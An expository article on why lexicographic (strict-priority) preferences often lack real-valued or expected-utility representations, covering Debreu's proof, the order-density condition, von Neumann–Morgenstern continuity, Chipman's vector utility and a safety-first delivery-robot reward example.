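# Real-valued utility representation of lexicographic preferences

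## Preferences, utility functions and strict priority

A lexicographic preference is a ranking that compares options on one criterion first and uses each later criterion only to break ties on the earlier ones. The name comes from the dictionary, which orders words by their first letter and uses later letters only for words that begin alike. A buyer who wants the safest car, and looks at price only among equally safe cars, has a lexicographic preference. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, mention a case common in engineering, in which a machine should above all reach its goal and, after that, take as little time as possible. Such rankings follow strict priority, which means that no gain on a lower criterion, however large, makes up for any loss on a higher one, however small.

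Economists usually describe people's preferences by assigning each option a single number, with higher numbers for better options. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from numerical rewards, do the same. Single numbers are easy to compare, add and average. But they are poorly suited to representing strict priority, and over continuous quantities no assignment of real numbers to options reproduces a lexicographic ranking.

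Some philosophers have endorsed strict priorities. Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), argued that some pleasures are higher in kind than others. He counted a pleasure as higher if people who know both it and another "would not resign it for any quantity of the other pleasure". Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, takes the passage as a sign that pleasures may be non-Archimedean, meaning that some differences in value are infinitely larger than others. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, put a principle of equal liberty ahead of the principle that governs economic and social inequalities, so that a society may arrange its inequalities of wealth and authority only in ways consistent with equal liberties. He called such an order "lexical" because he found "lexicographical" too cumbersome. A principle in a lexical order takes effect only when the earlier ones are fully met or do not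 apply. The first principle must therefore set a definite requirement that a society can fulfil, since an open-ended demand such as maximising total satisfaction would prevent the later principles from ever taking effect. Rawls offered the ordering as an approximation that holds under certain conditions, and he found older examples in Francis Hutcheson, Kant and Mill.

### Rankings and the numbers that represent them

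The formal theory starts with a preference relation ≿, where X ≿ Y means that a person considers X at least as good as Y. The person strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, when X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not. When both hold, the person is indifferent, written X ~ Y. Decision theorists usually require ≿ to be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options X and Y, X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X. It is transitive if X ≿ Z whenever X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z.

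Completeness and transitivity can both be disputed. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) points out that indifference between an apple and a banana is still a judgment about them, whereas a person may have no view on how to rank justice against mercy. Completeness allows indifference but rules out having no view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a harder example: it is doubtful that everyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. A well-known argument for transitivity, the money pump, is that someone who violates it can be exploited. Suppose someone finds Y at least as good as X and Z at least as good as Y, but strictly prefers X to Z. Starting with X, this person will swap it for Y, swap Y for Z, and then pay a little to get X back, ending with the original item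 and less money.

Lexicographic preferences meet both conditions. The first place where two lists of numbers differ determines which is better, so any two different lists can be compared and the ranking has no cycles. These preferences are therefore hard to represent with numbers for a reason other than failing either condition.

A utility function assigns a value to each option in such a way that the values reproduce the ranking:

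u(X) ≥ u(Y) exactly when X ≿ Y.

Such a function *represents* the preference relation. For a finite set of options, a real-valued utility function exists if and only if the relation is complete and transitive. The proof involves little more than ordering the options from worst to best, with ties sharing a place, and numbering the places. Only the order of the numbers matters, not the size of the gaps between them, so the values 1, 2 and 3 represent the same ranking of three options as −7, 0 and 5,000.

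### The lexicographic order and the delivery robot

To define the lexicographic order exactly, describe each option by a list of d numbers, one for each criterion, with the most important criterion first. Then x = (x₁, …, x_d) ranks above y = (y₁, …, y_d) when there is some position k such that

x₁ = y₁, …, x_{k−1} = y_{k−1}, and x_k > y_k.

Entries after position k do not affect the ranking. With two criteria, (4, 0) ranks above (3.99, 1,000,000) because 4 is greater than 3.99, regardless of the second entries. (4, 2) ranks above (4, 1) because the first entries are equal and 2 is greater than 1.

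A small example will serve from here on. A robot delivers parcels in a town, and its operator distinguishes three outcomes of a day's round:

- H: someone is hurt.
- A: nobody is hurt, and the robot delivers ten parcels.
- B: nobody is hurt, and the robot delivers nine parcels.

The operator gives avoiding harm strict priority over deliveries. Let the first entry be 1 if nobody is hurt and 0 otherwise, and let the second be the number of parcels delivered. Then A is (1, 10) and B is (1, 9), while H has 0 as its first entry and ranks below both, whatever its second entry. The ranking is A ≻ B ≻ H. Real numbers can represent it, for example 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for H, so a real-valued utility function is enough if the operator only ever has to choose between these three outcomes.

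The operator chooses a route or a speed rather than an outcome, and each choice brings some chance of each outcome. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, so the operator's strict priority has to extend to lotteries. Under the natural extension, the operator prefers the lottery with the smaller chance of H. If those chances are equal, the operator prefers the larger average number of parcels, which in this example means the larger chance of A. Parcels delivered on a day when someone is hurt don't affect this second comparison, provided H always counts for the same number, because H is equally likely in both lotteries. Suppose a slow route yields B for certain, and a fast route yields A except for a one-in-a-billion chance of H. The operator picks the slow route. If both routes carry the same one-in-a-billion risk, the operator picks the one more likely to deliver the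 tenth parcel.

### Two demands on a utility function

So far, the utilities only had to put the options in the right order. When options include lotteries, people usually also want to compute each lottery's utility as its expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Discussions of utility often conflate these two requirements, although numbers that order the options correctly can easily fail the second.

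The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses two even gambles to show that changing the scores can change which gamble looks better, even if the order of the outcomes stays the same. The first gamble has outcomes scored 2 and 4, averaging 3, and the second has outcomes scored 0 and 5, averaging 2.5, so the first looks better. If the highest score is raised from 5 to 10, the four outcomes keep their order, but the second gamble now averages 5 and looks better. The same problem arises for the robot. If H, B and A are scored 0, 1 and 2, an even gamble between H and A averages 1, the same as the score for B, nine parcels for certain. If they are scored 0, 9 and 10, the gamble averages 5, well below the 9 for B. Both scorings rank the three sure outcomes correctly, but whether an even chance of hurting someone is acceptable depends on which scoring is used.

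Shakerinava and colleagues keep the demands apart by definition. A utility function on lotteries is any real-valued function that gives a higher number to a preferred lottery. It is *linear* if the number for each lottery p is also the average over its outcomes:

u(p) = Σ p(o) u(o), summed over the outcomes o.

A function can rank all lotteries correctly without being linear. If u is a linear utility function with u(H) = 0 and u(A) = 1, cubing every lottery's score preserves the order. But the even gamble between H and A now scores 0.125 instead of 0.5, while the average of the new scores for H and A is still 0.5, so the new function is not linear. A ranking of lotteries might therefore lack a linear utility function either because no real-valued function represents its order or because some do but none is linear.

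### The four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences over lotteries can be represented by the expected value of a single real-valued utility function. Their axioms concern lotteries L, M and N, and compound lotteries such as αL + (1−α)N, which means tossing a biased coin that lands heads with probability α, then playing L on heads and N on tails.

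- **Completeness.** Any two lotteries are comparable: L ≿ M or M ≿ L.
- **Transitivity.** If L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N.
- **Independence.** Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred. For every α strictly between 0 and 1, L ≿ M exactly when αL + (1−α)N ≿ αM + (1−α)N.
- **Continuity.** Between a better and a worse lottery there is always a break-even mixture. If L ≿ M ≿ N, then some α between 0 and 1, endpoints included, gives αL + (1−α)N ~ M.

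Bowling and colleagues explain independence with two coins that both give chocolate on tails. On heads, one gives an apple and the other a banana. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer the apple coin, whatever the chance of heads, since the chocolate is the same in both.

Many people violate this seemingly harmless axiom in an experiment that the economist Maurice Allais introduced in the early 1950s. In one version, one of a hundred tickets is drawn at random. The first choice is between $2,400 whatever the ticket, and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure $2,400. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 now pay nothing under either option, and many of the same people switch to the gamble. The switch violates independence, because the two choices differ only on tickets where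 both options pay the same. Some decision theorists conclude that the axiom is too strong. Strict priority raises a different difficulty, because it conflicts with continuity.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. A preference relation on them satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a real-valued function u on the outcomes such that

L ≿ M exactly when Σ L(o) u(o) ≥ Σ M(o) u(o).

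In words, the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility.

The proof assigns the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any outcome in between, continuity guarantees a probability p at which the person is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. This probability is the outcome's utility. Independence then allows each outcome in a lottery to be replaced with its matching gamble without changing the lottery's rank. After these replacements, every lottery is a gamble between only the best and worst outcomes, and its chance of the best equals the average utility of its original outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Independence also implies that a larger chance of the best outcome is better, so the person prefers lotteries with higher average utility.

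The function u is unique up to the choice of scale and zero point. If u works, then so does au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function on the outcomes does. Suppose a tourist ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility must then be 3/4 if Amsterdam's is 0 and Cardiff's is 1, and 4 if Amsterdam's is 1 and Cardiff's is 5. Like Celsius and Fahrenheit, the two scales differ only in unit and zero point, so Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on both.

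So a score of −1,000 for H would mean nothing by itself. The gap between H and B matters only as a share of the gap between H and A. When H, B and A score 0, 9 and 10, that share is 0.9, and an operator with those utilities is indifferent between nine parcels for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of ten parcels and a 10% chance that someone is hurt. Any scoring of the three outcomes implies some probability of injury at which the operator is indifferent in this way.

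### Environment, policy, reward and return

Reinforcement learning applies the same framework to choices made over time. A program, called the agent, repeatedly observes its environment and takes an action, and the environment responds with a new observation and a reward. Alexander stresses that in traditional reinforcement learning this reward is a real number. In the most common model, the Markov decision process (MDP), the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The return is the sum of the rewards collected over time, often with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1: R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on. If the robot earns a reward of 1 for each parcel and γ is 0.9, a parcel delivered at the tenth step adds only about 0.39 to the return. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when a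 task has no end, since a reward of 1 at every step forever then adds up to 10. The environment, and sometimes the policy, involves chance, so each policy produces a lottery over whole histories of the robot's round. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return thus serves as a linear utility function, and whoever sets the rewards has to choose real numbers that make the expected return rank the robot's policies as the operator would.

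## Why no real-valued function ranks the lexicographic plane

Rewards can rank policies correctly only if suitable real numbers exist, as they do for the delivery robot's three outcomes. But suppose the operator compares rounds first by x, the smallest distance the robot kept from any pedestrian, and breaks ties by y, the battery charge left at the end. Both quantities vary continuously, so each round corresponds to a pair of real numbers (x, y). The set of all pairs of real numbers, in lexicographic order, is the lexicographic plane, and it has no real-valued utility function.

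Gerard Debreu proved in 1954 that no real-valued function represents the lexicographic ordering of the plane. His proof appeared in a footnote that the course notes *Chapter 1, Consumer Theory* describe as short but not easy. Economists had taken the existence of utility functions for granted since Vilfredo Pareto and Irving Fisher introduced indifference surfaces. *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (Uyanik and Khan, 2022) quotes a later judgment that Herman Wold, writing in 1943–44, seems to have been the first to see that a continuous utility function exists only under certain assumptions. Decades after Debreu's proof, *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist* (Varma, 1989) complained that finance textbooks, including one by Fama and Miller, still treated completeness and transitivity as sufficient for a utility function to exist.

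### Debreu's argument

Suppose that some function u represents the lexicographic plane. For any first entry x, the pairs (x, 0) and (x, 1) tie on the higher criterion, and 1 is greater than 0, so u(x, 0) < u(x, 1). The numbers between these two utilities form an interval I(x) of positive length.

Now take a larger first entry x′. The pair (x′, 0) ranks above (x, 1), because x′ > x settles the comparison. Therefore

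u(x, 0) < u(x, 1) < u(x′, 0) < u(x′, 1),

and all of I(x) lies below all of I(x′). There is one such interval for every real number x, and no two of them overlap.

Every interval of positive length contains a rational number, meaning a fraction of two whole numbers, so we can pick one from each interval. Since the intervals do not overlap, different values of x receive different rationals. The rationals are countable, meaning we can arrange them in a list with a first member, a second, a third and so on, so we could list the real numbers too. Georg Cantor proved that no such list can include every real number, so u does not exist.

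The argument applies to any real-valued function u, whether or not it is continuous, computable or a weighted sum. It uses only two values of the lower criterion, 0 and 1.

The contradiction also follows from the lengths of the intervals. If x is restricted to the numbers from 0 to 1, all the intervals lie between u(0, 0) and u(1, 1), a finite distance L apart. At most 100L of them can be 1/100 or longer, at most 1,000L can be 1/1,000 or longer, and so on. Every interval of positive length is eventually counted this way, so there can be only countably many. For the uncountably many remaining values of x, (x, 0) and (x, 1) would have to have the same utility.

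The same argument applies to rankings that look different from Debreu's example. Banerjee (2018), in *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences*, considers preferences that compare options by one function f and break ties with another function g. In one case, f is the sum x₁ + x₂ of two non-negative numbers and g is x₁x₂/(x₁ + x₂). If the numbers are two people's incomes, this ranking favours the larger total and, between equal totals, the more even split. For every r > 0, the split (r, r) ranks above an uneven split of the same total, such as (r − ε, r + ε). A utility function would therefore need a separate interval for each total, and, as before, there are too few rationals to put a different one in each interval. So a planner who cares about equality only as a tie-breaker has no real-valued utility function either. The argument does require g to break some ties.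 If f and g are both the sum, for example, the sum itself is a utility function.

### Why the number of points is not the obstacle

People often explain Debreu's result by saying that the plane has too many points to fit on a line. This is wrong, because the plane and the line have equally many points. To give each point of a unit square its own real number, interleave the decimal digits of its coordinates:

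(0.3719…, 0.5028…) becomes 0.35701298….

If each coordinate is written so that its decimal expansion does not end in infinitely repeating nines, different points always receive different numbers. To extend this to the whole plane, one can first map the plane one-to-one into the square.

Ranking the points of the square by these interleaved numbers, with higher numbers for better points, defines a preference that has no ties and has a utility function by construction. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, constructs a large family of such preferences, which strictly rank every pair of points in a space of any finite dimension and still have real-valued utilities. So the absence of ties isn't the obstacle either, although textbooks sometimes mention together that lexicographic preferences have no indifference curves and no utility function.

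The two rankings use the digits in different orders. The interleaved ranking compares the first digit of x, then the first digit of y, then the second digit of x, and so on. A big enough advantage in y can therefore outweigh a small disadvantage in x: (0.50, 0.90) scores 0.5900 and beats (0.51, 0.10), which scores 0.5110. The lexicographic ranking compares all the infinitely many digits of x before any digit of y. A real number has only one infinite sequence of digits, so putting all the digits of x first leaves no place for the digits of y.

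Varma remarks that a utility function can fail to exist even for a single good. This also follows from the fact that a line and a plane have equally many points. We can match each quantity of the good with a different point of the plane, leaving no point out, and rank the quantities as the lexicographic order ranks their matched points. No real-valued function represents this bizarre ranking, even though the options are ordinary numbers.

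### The exact condition

A set of options is order-dense if, whenever X ≻ Y, it has a member Z with X ≿ Z ≿ Y, where Z may be indifferent to X or Y. A complete and transitive preference has a real-valued utility function if and only if it has a countable order-dense subset. Mandler credits this theorem to Garrett Birkhoff (1948) and Debreu (1954).

One half of the proof constructs the utilities from the order-dense subset, listed as Z₁, Z₂, Z₃ and so on. For each n, an option X gets a credit of 1/2ⁿ if X ≿ Zₙ, and a further 1/2ⁿ if X ≻ Zₙ. The utility of X is the sum of its credits, which never exceeds 2. If X ≻ Y, then X gets every credit that Y gets, plus at least one more from a Zₙ that lies between them or is indifferent to one of them, so X has the higher utility. Indifferent options get the same credits and therefore have the same utility.

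For the other half, suppose a utility function u exists. For every two rational numbers a < b, we pick one option whose utility lies between a and b, if there is one. This gives countably many options, and whenever X ≻ Y has some option strictly between them, one of the picked options is also strictly between them. The remaining pairs X ≻ Y, with nothing strictly between them, are called *jumps*. Different jumps occupy separate intervals of utility, and each interval contains a rational, so there are only countably many jumps. Adding one option from each jump completes the order-dense set.

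In the lexicographic plane, every point between (x, 0) and (x, 1), inclusive, has first coordinate x. An order-dense subset therefore needs at least one point with first coordinate x for every real number x, so it cannot be countable. The points with two rational coordinates, for example, are countable and come arbitrarily close to every point of the plane in ordinary distance, but none lies between (π, 0) and (π, 1) in the lexicographic order, so they are not order-dense.

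Giarlotta (2004), in *Representable Lexicographic Products*, uses an equivalent condition that he credits to Isidore Fleischer. A ranking without ties has a utility function exactly when it has at most countably many jumps (pairs with nothing ranked between them) and some countable set has a member strictly between every two alternatives that don't form a jump. The lexicographic plane has no jumps; for example, (x, ½) lies between (x, 0) and (x, 1). It fails the second requirement because there are uncountably many values of x, and each needs a different member of the set between (x, 0) and (x, 1).

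### Continuous preferences

Debreu also proved that every complete, transitive and continuous preference over lists of d real numbers has a continuous utility function. This covers most of the preferences that economists use. A preference is continuous if small changes to the options cannot reverse a strict ranking. More exactly, if every option in a sequence is at least as good as Y and the sequence converges to X, then X is at least as good as Y, and the same holds with "at most" in place of "at least". Uyanik and Khan point out that the mathematician Samuel Eilenberg had proved the core of this theorem in 1941, for preferences without ties, and that Debreu credited him.

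Continuity guarantees that the lists of rational numbers are order-dense. Suppose X ≻ Y. Every option is better than Y or worse than X. By continuity, the options better than Y form an open region, and so do the options worse than X. An open region includes a small neighbourhood of each of its points. Since the space is in one piece, two open regions that together fill it must overlap. The overlap is also open, so it contains a list of rational numbers, which lies strictly between X and Y.

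Lexicographic preferences are not continuous. Rounds in which the robot keeps 2.1, 2.01, 2.001, … metres from the nearest pedestrian and ends with no charge (y = 0) all rank above (2, 1), but they converge to (2, 0), which ranks below (2, 1). The argument from overlapping regions also fails here, because the pairs ranked between (2, 0) and (2, 1) form a vertical line segment, which is not an open region of the plane.

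Discontinuity alone does not rule out a utility function, though. Suppose a rope buyer can use only whole metres. Lengths of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 metres are all worthless, but they converge to 1 metre, which has value. The preference is discontinuous, but rounding the length down to a whole number gives a utility function that represents it. To prove that the lexicographic plane has no utility function, one has to show that it lacks a countable order-dense subset.

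The proof of the most general version of Debreu's 1954 theorem was incomplete because it is difficult to make the utility function continuous. The recipe of credits puts the options in the right order, but the utility jumps as X passes each Zₙ, and when the Zₙ are the lists of rational numbers, these jumps occur everywhere. A single jump is easy to remove. If the utilities run from 0 up to but not including 1, and then from 2 to 3, subtracting 1 from the upper part closes the gap. Infinitely many closely packed jumps need a general argument, which Debreu supplied in 1964 with what is now called the Gap Lemma. A gap in a set of real numbers is a stretch of missing numbers between members of the set. By the lemma, any set of real numbers can be rescaled, preserving order, so that both endpoints of every remaining gap belong to the rescaled set. Gaps of that kind don't prevent the utility function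 from being continuous.

Herden and Mehta (1996), in *Open gaps, metrization and utility*, showed that Debreu's Gap Lemma and the theorem on continuous utility imply each other. *A simple proof of Debreu's Gap Lemma* (2010) gives a short proof suited to elementary textbooks. The missing step affected only the continuity of the utility function, and the proof that the lexicographic plane has no utility function never relied on it.

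### Which criterion causes the trouble

Some lexicographic preferences do have real-valued utilities, and which ones do depends on the values that each criterion can take. Suppose the higher criterion n is a whole number, such as minus the number of people hurt, and the lower criterion y is any real number. Then

u(n, y) = n + y / (2(1 + |y|))

represents the preference. The fraction rises with y but always stays between −½ and ½, so the lower criterion can never make up for a difference of 1 in the higher one. For instance, (3, 1,000,000) scores about 3.4999995 and (4, −1,000,000) scores about 3.5000005, so the second pair still ranks higher.

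The same formula works when the higher criterion is yes-or-no, with n equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no. An operator who cares first about whether anybody is hurt, and second about any real-valued quantity, therefore has a utility function over sure outcomes. Over lotteries, the higher criterion becomes the chance that someone is hurt, which can take any value from 0 to 1.

A utility function also exists when the higher criterion takes only rational values. Infinitely many rationals lie between any two, so the intervals of utility reserved for them cannot all have the same length. Instead, list the rationals as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on, and reserve an interval of length 1/2ⁿ for qₙ. Place the intervals in the order of the rationals, so that the interval for qₙ begins at the total length reserved for all smaller rationals. Within each interval, let the utility increase with y while staying strictly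 between the endpoints. The lengths add up to 1, so all the intervals fit, and the utility preserves the lexicographic order.

This method fails if the higher criterion can be any real number, even if the lower criterion is only yes or no, because uncountably many positive lengths never have a finite sum. *Continuous Lexicographic Preferences* (Knoblauch, 2003) examines the case where x is a number above 0 and up to 1, and the lower entry is 0 or 1. Nothing lies between (x, 0) and (x, 1), so any order-dense subset must contain one of the two for every x. Here, unlike in the full plane, the failure comes from uncountably many jumps. If the robot's operator ranks rounds by the exact distance kept from pedestrians, and then by whether the robot got back before dark, no real-valued utility function can represent the ranking.

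A lexicographic preference over one yes-or-no criterion and one continuous criterion has a real-valued utility function exactly when the yes-or-no criterion comes first. Giarlotta proved the general rule for lexicographic preferences that rank all combinations of values of finitely many criteria, where each criterion distinguishes at least two values. Such a preference has a real-valued utility function exactly when every criterion except the last has only countably many values and the last has a utility function on its own.

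Rounding the higher criterion is therefore enough to restore a utility function. If a sensor measures distance only to the nearest millimetre, the higher criterion has countably many values, and the formula for whole numbers applies. The operator then treats distances that round to the same millimetre as equal and ranks those options by battery charge.

Giarlotta's rule also extends to an endless sequence of criteria, provided that every one of them has countably many values. With yes-or-no criteria the utility is easy to write down. If bₙ is 1 when an option meets the n-th criterion and 0 otherwise, let

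u = 2b₁/3 + 2b₂/9 + 2b₃/27 + …

A single real number can represent a strict priority ordering over an infinite sequence of yes-or-no criteria. Meeting the n-th criterion adds 2/3ⁿ to an option's utility, which outweighs all the later criteria because together they add at most 1/3ⁿ. Powers of 2 would not work, because ½ equals ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + …, so an option that meets only the first criterion would tie with one that meets all the others. But if one more yes-or-no criterion comes after the whole infinite sequence to break any remaining ties, no real-valued utility function can represent the ranking. The infinite sequence has uncountably many possible results, so it acts like a continuous criterion ranked above the final one.

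### Other orders without a utility function

Beardon, Candeal, Herden and colleagues (2002), in *The non-existence of a utility function and the structure of non-representable preference relations*, classified all complete and transitive preferences that lack a real-valued utility. Once indifferent options are merged, every such preference belongs to at least one of four types, which they call long, planar, Aronszajn-like and Souslin. Campión, Candeal and Induráin (2009), in *Semicontinuous Planar Total Preorders on Non-Separable Metric Spaces*, restate the result with only the first three types, which together also cover the Souslin orders.

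A planar order contains a copy of some part of the lexicographic plane that has no utility function. A long order contains a copy of the first uncountable ordinal or its reverse. This ordinal has uncountably many members, each with a next member and only countably many before it. A utility function would need a separate interval for each step from one member to the next, and each interval would contain a different rational, but there are only countably many rationals. An Aronszajn order is uncountable and not long, and no uncountable part of it has a utility function.

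Long and Aronszajn orders are mostly constructions of set theory, while a strict priority between two measurable quantities produces a planar order. Campión and colleagues proved that a planar preference cannot be continuous on any metric space in which a continuous path joins every two options. On such a space, a strict priority that no real-valued utility function can represent always produces sudden reversals like the one between (2, 0) and (2, 1). Long orders can be continuous on spaces that have no countable dense subset. Such spaces occur in economic models that allocate resources over unlimited time, so continuity does not guarantee a utility function in those models.

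### Chipman's theorem

In 1960 the economist John Chipman proved that every complete and transitive preference has a lexicographic representation. This is an ordered list of real-valued functions in which the first function that distinguishes two options decides between them. The list may have to be transfinite, meaning that it continues with further entries after those numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. It must also be well-ordered, meaning that any non-empty selection of entries has a first member. Otherwise, the functions that distinguish two options might have no first member to decide between them.

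Mandler gives a short proof. Each option Z defines a yes-or-no test, which an option passes if it is at least as good as Z. A standard theorem of set theory lets us arrange all these tests in a well-ordered list, in no particular order of importance. If X ≻ Y, then by transitivity X passes every test that Y passes. X also passes the test for Z = X, which Y fails. So X passes the first test on which they differ, and the list ranks X above Y. If X and Y are indifferent, they pass exactly the same tests.

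This proof gives little insight into people's reasons for their preferences, because its tests restate the ranking and there are as many tests as options. Mandler is therefore more interested in how short a list can be. Ten yes-or-no tests are enough to rank 1,000 levels of preference, because ten answers can combine in 1,024 ways. A preference with a real-valued utility u needs at most an ordinary infinite sequence, with one test for each rational number r, which X passes if u(X) is at least r. Conversely, the sum with powers of 3 turns any such sequence into a real-valued utility. So a preference has a real-valued utility exactly when an ordinary sequence of yes-or-no tests can represent it. For the lexicographic plane, the list has to include one infinite sequence of tests for x followed by another for y.

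Chipman concluded that utility is by nature a vector, or list of numbers, compared lexicographically. *Continuous Multi-utility Representations of Preorders and the Chipman Approach* (2024) recounts that he found this easier to understand than utility as a single number. He also objected that a real-valued utility requires a countable order-dense subset, a condition he said had no intuitive economic meaning. Knoblauch illustrates such a vector with a team of executives choosing between two options. The top executive decides unless she is indifferent, in which case she passes the choice to her deputy, who does the same. Each executive has an ordinary utility function, and the list of these functions represents the team's preference, even when no single real-valued function could.

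How long the vector must be depends on the preference. The lexicographic plane needs only two numbers, x and y. A strict priority among d criteria, each free to take any real value, needs d numbers. Giarlotta cites a 1995 proof by Salma Kuhlmann that no lexicographic representation can use fewer. Varma notes that for some orders, including the long orders, even a countably infinite vector of real numbers is too short.

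## Strict priority over lotteries

The scores 2, 1 and 0 represent the operator's ranking of the three sure outcomes, A ≻ B ≻ H. Lotteries over just these three outcomes raise the same problem as the lexicographic plane, because the higher-priority criterion is then the chance of harm, which varies continuously.

A lottery over the three outcomes gives H with probability h, A with probability a, and B with the remaining probability, 1 − h − a. The operator prefers the lottery with the lower h and compares a only when h is the same, so no two different lotteries tie.

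This ranking follows from a simpler assumption, which Shakerinava and colleagues call Safety First, that a lottery with any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every lottery with none. The assumption does not compare two risky lotteries, but independence extends it to them. Suppose X has a 1% chance of H and Y has a 2% chance. Each can be described as a 1% chance of H and a 99% chance of playing a second lottery. X's second lottery has no chance of H, while Y's has a chance of about 1%. Safety First ranks X's second lottery above Y's, so by independence X is better overall. If X and Y have the same chance of H, independence lets us ignore that chance and compare only their chances of A and B. So an operator who accepts independence, and who would never trade certain safety for parcels, must also minimise the risk when every available route carries some.

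### The missing break-even mixture

The continuity axiom requires some mixture αA + (1−α)H to be exactly as good as B. When α is 1, the mixture is A, which is better than B. When α is less than 1, the mixture carries some chance of harm and B carries none, so B is better. The choice between the robot's fast and slow routes is the case α = 0.999999999. No mixture is exactly as good as B, so continuity fails, and by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem no linear utility function represents the operator's preferences.

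Two other versions of the axiom, both set out by Ozbek (2023) in *Expected utility, independence, and continuity*, also fail. Archimedean continuity requires that, if A ≻ B ≻ H, some mixture giving both A and H a positive chance is better than B and another is worse. Here every such mixture is worse. Mixture continuity, which Herstein and Milnor used in 1953, requires the values of α at which the mixture is no better than B to form a closed set, meaning one that contains its limits. For the operator, the set contains every value from 0 up to but not including 1, so it lacks its limit, 1. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) note in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* that the two versions are equivalent for preferences that are complete, transitive and independent, so replacing one with the other doesn't help for any such preferences.

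Continuity applies even to trivial preferences. The essay *VNM expected utility theory* gives the example of someone who prefers green socks to red ones. Under the axiom, this person must be willing to give up some small chance of immortality to get the green pair.

### Why nonlinear scores fail as well

Preferences that violate continuity have no expected utility representation, but a real-valued utility function may still represent them. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) describes a pessimist who judges a lottery only by the worst prize it might yield. If the pessimist ranks A ≻ B ≻ H, any mixture of A and H with some chance of H is as bad as H, so no mixture is exactly as good as B and continuity fails. A utility function can still represent these preferences by assigning each lottery 0, 1 or 2 when its worst possible prize is H, B or A, respectively. A pessimistic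 operator would regard a one-in-a-billion risk of injury as no better than certain injury, whereas the operator with a strict priority cares how large the risk is.

That sensitivity to the size of the risk makes the operator's ranking impossible to score. For every chance of harm h from 0 up to but not including 1, consider two lotteries:

- L(h) gives H with probability h and B otherwise.
- M(h) gives H with probability h and A otherwise.

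Suppose some real-valued function u represents the ranking. L(h) and M(h) are equally risky and M(h) offers the better prize, so u(L(h)) < u(M(h)). Now take a smaller risk h′ < h. L(h′) is safer than M(h), which settles the comparison, so

u(L(h)) < u(M(h)) < u(L(h′)) < u(M(h′)).

Each value of h therefore has its own interval of utilities, and the intervals do not overlap. Each interval would have to contain a different rational number, but there are too few rational numbers for this, so u does not exist, as in Debreu's proof for the plane. This holds whether or not u averages the scores of the outcomes. Ozbek states that lexicographic rankings of this kind have no real-valued representation, "expected utility or not". Russell's *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (2020) also uses the lexicographic order on lotteries over three outcomes as a simple example of preferences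 that real-valued utilities cannot represent.

If only lotteries with rational probabilities were allowed, the higher criterion would have countably many values, and a real-valued utility function would exist. The function still could not be linear, because however low the score of H, a small enough rational chance of H would make the average favour A's extra parcel, contrary to the strict priority.

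The difficulty would not arise without the tie-breaker. If the operator cared only about the chance of harm, scoring H as 0 and both A and B as 1 would represent the preference, and a lottery's expected utility would be its chance of avoiding harm. Osborne and Rubinstein use this kind of ranking, by the total probability of a "good" prize, as an example of a preference that satisfies both independence and continuity.

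Strict priorities over lotteries also arise in finance. *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) describes an investor, modelled by Chipman, who first minimises the probability of ruin and then maximises expected wealth. The proof above applies to this investor with only bankruptcy and two positive levels of wealth as outcomes. It also applies to an investor who first maximises the chance of reaching some target wealth. Chipman proposed this second rule to explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

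### Continuity as the exact condition

Suppose that a preference over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence. Then it has a real-valued utility function if and only if it also satisfies continuity. If it does, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that it has a linear utility function. For the converse, we can show that any violation of continuity contains a copy of the operator's problem.

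Suppose X ≻ Y ≻ Z, and no mixture of X and Z is as good as Y. Independence implies that mixtures of X and Z improve as the chance of X rises. There is therefore a cutoff chance of X above which the mixtures are better than Y and below which they are worse. Let C be the mixture at the cutoff. By assumption, C is either better or worse than Y.

If C is better than Y, any mixture of C with a positive chance of Z falls below the cutoff and is worse than Y. C, Y and Z are then related in the same way as A, B and H. Independence again extends the priority to pairs of lotteries that both include some chance of Z, and the argument from non-overlapping intervals rules out a utility function.

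If C is worse than Y, then any mixture of C with a positive chance of X is better than Y. X acts as an infinitely good outcome, and the same argument works in reverse. This happens with the robot if the operator also counts parcels delivered on a day when someone is hurt. Ten parcels and an injury are then better than no parcels and an injury, but even a tiny chance of a safe round in place of the injury outweighs all ten parcels. McCarthy and colleagues give a starker example with torture, torture plus a dollar, and the status quo as the three outcomes.

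So if preferences over all lotteries satisfy independence and some real-valued function puts the lotteries in the right order, some linear function does too. This can fail without independence, as the pessimist's preferences show. The pessimist is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B, because both have the same worst prize. Independence would require a strict preference for the lottery, since it replaces part of the chance of B with something better.

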